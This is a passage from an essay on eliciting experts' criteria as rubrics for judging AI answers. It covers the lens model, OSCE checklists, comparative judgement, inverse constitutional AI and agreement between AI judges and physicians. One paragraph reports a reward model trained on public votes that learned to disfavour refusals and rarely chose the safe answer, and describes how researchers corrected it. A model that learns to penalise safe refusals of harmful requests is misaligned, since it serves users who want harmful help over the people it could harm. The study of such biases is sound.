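Language models can now do some of what Biederman and Shiffrar did for Carlson. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 700 online mathematics lessons for young children. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2, followed by replies from a novice tutor and an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert teachers and condensed their advice into three steps. Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the novice and expert replies and write its own guide.

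People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then received one of several guides, or none, and replied to pupils' mistakes. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. Those given the guide inferred from experts' replies came closer to the experts' scores than those given the experts' own advice. The inferred guide captured how experts phrase their replies especially well, and phrasing seems like something a teacher would do well without mentioning it.

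Two features of the experiment may have helped the inferred guide. GPT-4o both wrote the guide and scored the replies, so it may have favoured its own idea of good tutoring. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring by having human tutors rate a sample, and the tutors agreed with one another fairly well. The experts also had to fit their advice into three steps, and Cho and colleagues list a flexible format among the conditions for success. A teacher with a full page and some examples of bad replies might have done better.

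In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to recover criteria from reviewers' margin comments on drafts. A model first proposes a rubric that would explain the comments. It then uses the rubric to predict what a reviewer said about particular passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the rubric where they differ. An AI judge scored the final predictions from 0 to 10. The average score over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric and 4.93 with one.

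But in seven of the nine tasks, a model had generated the comments from existing criteria, so a rubric certainly existed. The average gain on those seven was about 2.4 points. Scores rose much less on the two collections of real human comments, from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The essay score had little room to rise, but the proposal score had plenty, so the rubric evidently left out most of what the proposal reviewers were responding to. Some of that may have been individual taste, or subject knowledge that no reusable rubric would contain.

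### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

If experts can't be relied on to volunteer their criteria, a developer might ask them to explain each choice as they make it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that explaining a choice can change it. They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with trained tasters' rankings was 0.11 for the students who had explained their jam preferences and 0.55 for the others.

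Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons think of whatever is easiest to say, such as that a jam is chunky, and then rate the jam by it. A physician who explains every choice between two answers might likewise begin to favour the answer with the more obvious virtues. Her explanations would then match her choices, and a developer might infer that the explanations were accurate.

A second experiment is closer to scoring with a rubric. Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about university courses and compared their choices with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the experts than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering many attributes made the students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less between courses.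 A rubric could likewise make examiners distinguish less between answers, since even a poor answer usually does a few things right.

An extract in the MIT Press Reader, from a book by two psychologists sceptical about unconscious thought, raises some good objections. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes. They may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their reasons. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave reasons immediately after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, though five is too few to show much.

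The students were not experts, which is the more important limitation for rubrics. Professional tasters have a vocabulary for what they notice, and the ones whose rankings Wilson and Schooler used had rated each jam on a list of sensory characteristics. The experiment therefore can't show that itemized judgment is worse in general, but it suggests that people do badly with criteria they have just made up. This fits Claxton's complaint about children who invent a theory of evaporation when a researcher asks for one. A developer could easily guard against this problem by having physicians make some of their choices before anyone asks them for reasons.

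### Criteria that change during marking

Experts can also change their criteria after they start using them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who worked with language models as they set up an automatic evaluation of how well a model extracted names of people, organizations and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants could write criteria, accept ones that GPT-4 suggested, or begin by grading some outputs as good or bad.

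Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Others realized they hadn't decided how to handle hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, and another wanted it to extract the name without the symbol. Both had accepted a criterion against hashtags in the output, and both got the same code to enforce it.

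Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging some outputs, because they need criteria to grade outputs but have to do some grading to work out what those criteria are. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

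Drift doesn't always improve the criteria. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realized it was too strict for its purpose, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. Shankar and colleagues had no independent standard of a good output, so they couldn't tell which. One participant twice failed an output that he or she didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. The nine participants worked on someone else's task for about an hour, so their views were less settled than a physician's would be about medical advice.

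A longer study found less change. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching consultants helped write the evaluation criteria. The wording of the criteria became more descriptive as the consultants reviewed it, but they made no major changes to the structure after using the chatbot. They knew roughly what they wanted from the beginning, perhaps because they were experienced educators judging the kind of advice they themselves gave.

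Experts may be able to choose the main headings of a rubric in advance, but the boundaries and exceptions probably depend on what the model does. Gunjal and colleagues derived their rubrics from reference answers before the model in training had written anything. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during training by comparing new answers as the model produces them. Some of the added criteria penalize answers that list too many things, a fault a rubric writer might not think of until a model started doing it.

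### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools have compared written criteria with holistic judgment for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move through a series of stations and perform a task at each, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner may tick off items on a checklist, give a few overall ratings, or do both.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 practising family physicians each interviewed two actors playing patients with psychiatric complaints. The physicians got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

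A likely reason is that experienced doctors don't need to ask every question. Suppose a patient complains of low mood, and the checklist gives one mark for each of 20 standard questions. A student quickly asks 17 of them. A physician notices that the patient has mentioned a week of spending a lot of money and hardly sleeping, and takes several minutes to find out whether this was a manic episode, so she asks only 11 of the standard questions. The student scores 17 and the physician 11, although the physician may have discovered that the usual treatment for depression could be dangerous for this patient.

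However, the overall ratings in the experiment may not have been right. Hodges and colleagues also asked candidates for a diagnosis two minutes into each interview and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups. With 14 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference, but examiners may also have been rewarding a confident, experienced manner. The overall ratings concerned how candidates conducted the interview, while the checklist concerned what they asked, so the two scores differed in subject as well as format.

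Later research has been more favorable to checklists. In 2015, Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings to assess the same performances, mostly in simulations. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either method. Overall ratings were more consistent from one station to another, and one rating scale could serve for many tasks, whereas each task needed its own checklist. Homer, Fuller and colleagues (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, interpret the review as showing that the evidence for checklists is stronger than people had thought.

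Wood and Pugh tested the original claim in 2019, pointing out that it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. At only one station, the ratings rose but the checklist scores didn't.

This is fairly strong evidence that checklists can detect growing competence, but weaker evidence about full expertise, because nobody in the study had more than about four years of training after medical school. A checklist scores an omitted question the same way for everyone, but a second-year resident has probably forgotten it, while a physician with twenty years' experience may have skipped it because the patient's last answer made it unnecessary.

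Whether a checklist penalizes expertise also depends on the task. An expert inserting a tube into a large vein still has to sterilize the skin, so a checklist item for this would rarely penalize expertise. The risk is greatest when a good practitioner can get the same result without some of the steps that earn marks. Limited time makes this worse, because the physician loses the chance to earn marks elsewhere while she explores the possible manic episode. A rubric for a model's answers could have the same fault if most of its items give marks for mentioning something.

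Better checklist items can remove much of the problem. Homer and colleagues describe checklists that contain only the essential parts of a task, combine small actions into larger items, and let examiners mark each item as not done, done or done well. In the example above, the examiners could replace six questions about symptoms with "establishes whether the patient has had a manic episode" and give it six marks. The physician would then get full credit for her detour. But an examiner would have to decide whether she had established it, which takes more medical judgment than hearing whether she asked a question.

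The choice of weights can change whether a candidate passes. Homer and colleagues used simpler weights to rescore a 13-station final-year examination. The pass rate barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.7%, but eight candidates had a different result. Five passed only with the simpler weights and three only with the original ones. These eight were 3% of all candidates but about 30% of those near the pass mark. Scores from the original weights, which were based on professional judgment, agreed better with the examiners' overall grades.

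Examiners can ignore small changes in the score of a candidate far above the pass mark. Reinforcement learning has no pass mark, and even small differences between answers count. Weights that would hardly matter in an examination could therefore matter more in training, particularly when the answers are similar in quality.

### Marking by comparison

Schools and universities have also tried assessing work without criteria. In comparative judgement, a teacher reads two pieces of work and says which is better. Many teachers do this with many pairs, and software turns the results into a score for each piece. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927. The method is in effect expert feedback applied to essays, and the software commonly uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

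The scores can be very reliable. Reliability, measured from 0 to 1, estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the essays rather than chance. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 such assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces, a hundred essays would need about 600 judgments at 12 comparisons each, or 1,500 at 30 each.

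Conventional marking of essays is often much less consistent. In 2018 Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, estimated how likely candidates were to receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given them. The probability was 96% for a mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature, although examiners had detailed mark schemes for both.

These figures don't show that teachers judge better without criteria. The Ofqual figures depend on how close together the grade boundaries are, so they can't be compared directly with a reliability coefficient. More importantly, comparative judgement combines the opinions of many people, whereas an examination script usually gets one marker. Pooling makes any method more reliable. If one marker's scores have reliability r, the average of n equally good markers has reliability

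n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, three markers would reach a reliability of 0.82 and six would reach 0.90. Six people marking a hundred essays with a rubric would make 600 judgments, each of which would presumably take longer than a comparison. A fair test would give both methods the same number of teacher-hours.

Some of the highest published reliability figures are also inflated. Some systems save work by mostly pairing essays that earlier judgments suggest are close in quality. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations that this can produce a high reliability figure even when the judgments are random.

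Teachers can also agree for bad reasons. If they all favour long essays with neat handwriting, their scores will be reliable but partly wrong, and no list of criteria will reveal this bias. The scores also don't show which essays are good enough to pass, just as a reward model's scores have no fixed point. Examiners can find the pass mark by mixing in essays whose grades they have already settled, which again means using examples to set a standard.

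Comparative judgement shows that teachers share a good deal of judgment they can use without first writing it down, but it can't show that no one could write it down. After a round of comparisons, someone could study the ranked essays and try to write a rubric that reproduces the order, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chick sexing.

### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

The Australian education scholar Royce Sadler doubted that any such rubric could determine a grade. He argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that markers sometimes find a piece of work much better or worse as a whole than its scores on the criteria imply. Suppose a history department gives up to 20 marks each for argument, evidence, structure, sources and style. One essay gets 14 for everything, a total of 70. Another gets 19 for argument and 12 for each of the others,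 a total of 67, but it proves that historians have been misdating the main document on the subject. Most historians would give the second essay the higher grade.

The department could add a criterion for originality, but Sadler argues that the qualities that might matter are too numerous to list, and that the ones that do matter depend on the particular work. He had earlier distinguished manifest criteria, which a marker consciously uses, from latent ones, which come to mind only when a piece of work makes them relevant. For example, no one adds a rubric criterion against copying the conclusion from the introduction until a student does it. The participants who wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output had the same experience.

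Part of what looks like tacit judgment may be written down somewhere else. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of tests based on professional writing tasks, includes a university assignment for which students saw a general rubric while the instructor marked with a private one with more specific expectations. Someone who had only the public rubric might think the instructor was relying on intuition. A developer who asks experts for their criteria should also ask for any notes they use when marking.

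Sadler shows that a preset rubric can give the wrong grade, but not how often. In the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, checklist scores and overall ratings correlated at about 0.76, so examiners using the two methods mostly put candidates in a similar order. Some of the remaining disagreement would be ordinary error. If an essay like the one about the misdated document appears once in two hundred, a department could keep its rubric and let markers refer exceptional work to a second reader.

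He also tends to assume that when the total and the overall impression disagree, the impression is right. It often is when the marker is good and the work is unusual. But a marker may be responding to a confident style or a conclusion she agrees with, and applying the criteria can then lead her to recheck the evidence. A department could find out whether the impression or the total is right more often by giving the disputed essays to several historians who haven't seen either mark.

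Sadler kept criteria, but he wanted markers to judge the whole work first and then use whatever criteria explained that judgment, including unlisted ones. He thought a list would mean little to someone who had not seen enough work to know what its words referred to, so students would learn to mark this way by judging many pieces of work themselves and discussing them with a teacher.

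## Statistical models that recover the rules behind judgments

Each mark an examiner gives an essay is evidence of what she looks for, even if she can't list it all. With enough of her marks, a statistician can search for a rule that roughly reproduces them, without asking her anything. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested doing this for corn judges, as Dawes recalls in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

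This approach doesn't depend on experts' own accounts of their criteria, which leave much out. If the rule reproduces nearly all of the examiner's marks, it puts most of her judgment in writing, whether or not she could have written it herself. If the rule often fails to predict her marks, she may be using skill that the rule doesn't capture, or she may be inconsistent. Psychologists can tell these apart, at least when they can find out whether her marks or the rule's were right.

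### The lens model

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts how well applicants will do at university from their test scores, school grades and references. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. A statistician can fit two formulas to them, each a weighted sum of the same cues. The tutor's formula comes as close as possible to her predictions, and the best formula comes as close as possible to the students' actual results. This comparison is known as the lens model, and it comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 relates the tutor's accuracy to the two formulas:

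r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r | How closely the tutor's predictions match the students' results |
| Re | How closely the best formula matches the results |
| Rs | How closely the tutor's formula matches her own predictions |
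| G | How closely the two formulas' predictions match each other |
| C | How closely the two formulas' errors match each other |

The first term of the equation is the accuracy the tutor gets from using the cues as a formula would. This accuracy is lower if she weights the cues badly (a low G), if she uses them inconsistently (a low Rs), or if the cues predict the results poorly (a low Re).

C is the important term for tacit knowledge because it measures valid judgment that the tutor's formula leaves out. Suppose an applicant's cues are average, but the tutor predicts an excellent result because of something in the applicant's essay. Her formula will underestimate her prediction. If the student then does excellently, the best formula will underestimate the result too, and if this happens regularly, C will be positive. If the tutor departs from her formula only because of her mood, her departures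 will be unrelated to the results, and C will be about zero. The two square roots reduce C's effect when the formulas leave little unexplained.

For example, let G = 1, Re = Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.2. The two halves of the equation give 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.07, so the tutor's accuracy is 0.71. If the university replaced her with her formula, which applies her weights with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to G × Re = 0.80. The tutor uses some knowledge that her formula leaves out, but her inconsistency lowers her accuracy more than this knowledge raises it. She would be more accurate than her formula only if C were above about 0.44.

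The university could also combine the formula with the tutor's own judgments. Adding her departures from the formula to its predictions, with the best possible weight, would raise accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.81. But her inconsistency lowers the measured C. If only a quarter of the variation in her departures came from things she would notice again, that part alone would have a C of 0.4, and adding it to the formula would raise accuracy to 0.84. One way to recover that part is to average the judgments of many tutors who notice the same things.

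### Formulas that beat the people they copy

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas of this kind. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Other clinicians had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. Psychologists at the time believed that the difference between the two diagnoses lay in the pattern of the scores and that adding the scores up would miss it, so the task seemed well suited to judgment that is hard to write down.

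Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings, and 86% of these formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

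Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which removed much of the individual inconsistency. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them correlated at 0.33. C rose from 0.08 for the typical psychologist to 0.13 for the averaged ratings. So the psychologists probably shared some valid judgment that a weighted sum missed, but it added only about 0.02 to the correlation. A single psychologist did worse than a formula mainly because individual ratings were inconsistent.

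Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested whether the formulas' weights captured the psychologists' expertise. They replaced the weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They tried ten thousand sets of random weights for each of five earlier studies, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table gives average correlations with the correct answers.

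| What people predicted | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
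| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Dawes calls a formula "improper" if its weights weren't chosen to fit the outcome. Random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from people's judgments, and equal weights did better every time. This is because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people similarly. Even if two cues are unrelated, totals that count the first cue twice correlate at 0.80 with totals that count the second cue twice.

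For rubrics, this implies that choosing the right items matters more than fine-tuning their weights, at least when the answers vary a lot in quality.

Experts are still needed to choose the items and, often, to decide whether a case satisfies them. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features predicted survival when a statistician combined them. The doctors could see features in a biopsy that a layperson couldn't, but they combined them poorly. A rubric would have combined the features for them, but someone would still have had to recognize those features in the biopsy.

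### How much experts know that the formulas don't

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. The averages given here are from the 2007 version.

| | All tasks | Novices | People with some training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judges (r) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
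| Match between the formulas (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictability of the judge (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Valid judgment outside the formula (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the judge's formula (G × Re) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The overall average for C, 0.05, is a poor guide to expertise. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises in which novices learned to use two or three artificial cues, so there was little else to know. Karelaia and Hogarth also often entered zero when a paper reported no value for C.

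The experts' average of 0.17 is more informative, although it comes from only 27 tasks. It accounts for about 0.06 of their accuracy of 0.49 when entered into the equation with their other averages. Replacing novices with their formulas improved accuracy by 0.11, but replacing experts improved it by only about 0.01. Experts seem to know something that the formulas leave out, and this knowledge almost makes up for their inconsistency.

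Some of this knowledge probably concerned cues that the researchers hadn't recorded. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed in many other ways. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error.

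Karelaia and Hogarth's results on learning are more encouraging for written criteria. People improved most at using the cues when someone told them how the cues were related to the outcome. Seeing the outcome after each judgment didn't reliably help, and neither did being shown the weights they had been using. In these tasks, people learned something from a written rule that they did not learn from experience alone. But most of the tasks were simple and had a correct rule to teach, which a physician trying to explain tact doesn't have.

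### What the formulas can't show

Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients and had only 11 numbers as information, so they could not notice, for example, a patient answering a voice that nobody else could hear. Dawes found no study in which clinical judgment beat a statistical formula when both used the same recorded information. This is strong evidence about how well people combine recorded information, but much weaker evidence about whether the record contains everything an expert would have noticed.

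A high C also doesn't prove that the missing judgment is hard to write down. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and formulas copying them 72%, so the officers seemed to know something the formulas missed. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and refitted the formulas. This time, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied, so at least some of the officers' apparent insight came from a fault in the first formulas. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the officers or the first formulas did.

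Rare but decisive facts are a more serious problem. Suppose one medical answer in 500 recommends a drug that is dangerous for the particular patient, and a physician always rejects such answers. The people in Karelaia and Hogarth's review made an average of 88 judgments each. A sample of 88 answers would have only about a 16% chance of including even one such case, so the formula would probably miss the physician's rule. Leaving out the rule would also barely affect a correlation, because a correlation doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does.

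The lens model also needs an outcome to compare the judgments with. Without one, a researcher can still measure how well a formula reproduces an expert's judgments (Rs), but can't calculate C. If a physician prefers a reply to a frightened patient for reasons that the formula misses, she may have seen something important or made a mistake, and the researcher can't tell which from her choice alone. Developers who train models on people's preferences usually have no such outcome.

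### Turning preferences into principles

A reward model is a modern version of the formula that copies a judge. It is far more flexible than a weighted sum of 11 scores, but nobody can read its rules, so several research groups have tried to recover readable rules from the preference data used to train reward models.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. They look for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce people's choices. Their method has five steps:

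1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often the principle picks the answer that the person picked.
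5. The principles with the best records become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it often recovered something close to the original rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reproduced the majority's choices about equally well with and without the extracted constitution. Its choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences, so this result provides little evidence of how much the constitution had captured.

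For a clearer test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels, so that the judge, GPT-4o, had to pick the answers people had rejected. Its own preferences now lowered its agreement with the labels, so any improvement had to come from the constitution. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels. With one extracted from 324 pairs, it agreed with 61% on the other 324.

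The written principles clearly conveyed some of what the judge needed, but some was lost. A judge that picked the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have scored 66%. The constitution had replaced the judge's detailed sense of a good answer with a few general statements, which were a slightly worse guide even when the aim was to pick bad answers. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o also did very slightly worse with the constitution on the normal labels. They suggest that it may have followed the short list in cases where it would otherwise have made a more nuanced choice. A developer who gives a rubric to a capable AI judge could have the same problem.

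When Findeis and colleagues had few preferences to learn from, their constitutions outperformed a reward model trained on the same pairs, but the researchers expect a reward model to do better with plenty of data. This makes sense because the principles rely on what the AI judge has already learned about words such as "polite", whereas a reward model has to learn more from the choices themselves.

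### Features that people can name

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used much larger datasets to measure how far readable features fall short of a reward model. The seven collections of preferences included votes from Reddit and from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The study left out questions with objectively correct answers.

Their method first converts each of the two answers into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe the difference between the two embeddings using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature is strong. Finally, a simple statistical model estimates how each feature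 affects people's choices, after allowing for the length of the answers.

Movva and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.766. By their calculation, about four features per pair were enough to achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Where annotators had written explanations, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

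However, the predictions used the features' numerical values, not their written descriptions. When a language model applied the descriptions to new pairs, its verdicts correlated with the numerical values at an average of only 0.33. On average, the descriptions of about 20 of the 32 features passed a test of statistical significance. The descriptions give people a good idea of what the features mean but are not equivalent to them, so someone who had only the descriptions would probably predict fewer choices correctly than the 67% figure suggests.

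An accurate description can also make a bad rule. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators were politically in the centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment was an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Someone asking for a cheap hotel, for instance, didn't want to read about carbon emissions. The annotators were probably applying a standard like "stay on the subject", which an algorithm had recovered as "avoid sustainability". Training a model to avoid sustainability could make it worse at answering questions about climate policy.

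Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, try to avoid such mistakes by asking people to correct the inferred rules. They point out that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. Nothing in an ordinary preference model favours the first explanation. So a language model lists plausible reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, the person sees what the preference model has inferred and can edit it.

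Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Guiding the preference model towards the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits improved them further. So the words provided information about people's preferences that their choices alone had not, at least when the model had a limited number of choices to learn from.

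Chatbot answers look harder to describe this way. The named dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between the texts of different dilemmas, films or wines, but only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers. This suggests that the fifteen dimensions miss many of the ways one answer can differ from another. The figures don't measure how many choices the dimensions explain, however, since most differences between two texts don't affect anyone's preference.

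### How much of the unexplained part is noise

Even a complete description of people's preferences wouldn't predict all of their choices, because people misread answers, get tired, and sometimes have to choose between two equally good answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people it hired to compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

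This figure can be used to estimate the best score that any predictor could achieve. Suppose all pairs are equally difficult, and each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two people agree if both pick it or neither does, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p = 0.84. A perfect predictor would always name the more popular answer and would match 84% of individual choices. If instead everyone agrees on some pairs and the rest are coin tosses, the best possible score is only 73%. The real limit should lie somewhere between the two.

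Comparing this with the results of Movva and colleagues requires converting their scores into percentages of choices predicted correctly. The conversion below is approximate because it assumes that the predictors' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Predictor | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Readable features | about 62% |
| Reward model | about 70% |
| Another person (InstructGPT) | about 73% |
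| Best possible predictor | 73–84% |

On these figures, the features fail to predict about 38 of every 100 choices. Noise that nothing could predict would account for between 16 and 27 of those, or roughly two-fifths to seven-tenths. The reward model predicts another 8 correctly, and both it and the features miss the remaining 3 to 14. This estimate is rough because the agreement figure comes from different data. Visitors to a public website may well agree less often than OpenAI's trained annotators, in which case noise would account for more.

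Some disagreement reflects consistent personal taste. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most people preferred the lists. Learning this one preference for each person improved the predictions slightly. Two physicians may likewise differ consistently about how bluntly to give bad news. A rule that averages their choices would treat this difference as noise, and might recommend a compromise that neither likes.

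Some of the reward model's advantage over the features comes from copying voters' preferences more closely than a short list of principles would, including preferences that its developers wouldn't want. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference was against answers that refused a request, often a harmful one. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time in a standard safety test, where guessing would get 25%. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the 1,000 clearest examples and reversed their labels, which raised the score to 46.2% without noticeably harming the model's other abilities. Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, similarly used sparse autoencoders to reduce reward models' wrong preferences about harmful and invented content, without retraining them.

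Most of the people in these datasets were members of the public or hired annotators, so the results are weak evidence of how much information the same process would lose from a specialist's choices. To find out, a developer could build on Goldberg's averaging by having several physicians independently judge the same pairs of answers, then looking for pairs where nearly all of them agree but the extracted principles favor the other answer. Random noise would rarely produce such agreement. The physicians might share a bias, but they might also be responding to something the principles omit.

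## How closely AI judges with rubrics agree with experts

A developer who replaces physicians with a rubric and an AI judge will want to know how often the judge would agree with a physician. Some researchers measure agreement on whether an answer satisfies a rubric item, such as "advises calling an ambulance". Others measure agreement on which of two answers is better overall.

Agreement on separate rubric items can be very different from agreement on which answer is better overall. Suppose a physician and an AI judge give identical verdicts on all seven items of a rubric, and answer B satisfies one more item than answer A. The judge will prefer B, but the physician may prefer A because B also recommends a dangerous drug that no item mentions. The opposite can happen because errors on separate items may cancel out in the total. *iRULER* (2026) describes a test in which two university writing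 tutors agreed only moderately with an AI judge about separate aspects of an essay (0.53 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but closely about the total score (0.88).

### Agreement on single criteria

HealthBench, the medical test set with clinicians' criteria, includes 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts for checking AI judges, in which 186 physicians decided whether answers met one of 34 general criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

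A simple percentage can flatter a judge. The physicians said "yes" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "yes" would match 77% of their verdicts without reading anything. Researchers therefore often use a measure called macro F1. They first calculate

F1 for "yes" = 2 × (cases where both say "yes") / (judge's "yes" verdicts + expert's "yes" verdicts)

They then do the same for "no" and average the two scores. The judge that always says "yes" gets 0.87 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which average to 0.44. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.71.

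Another common measure, kappa (κ), removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. Two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51.

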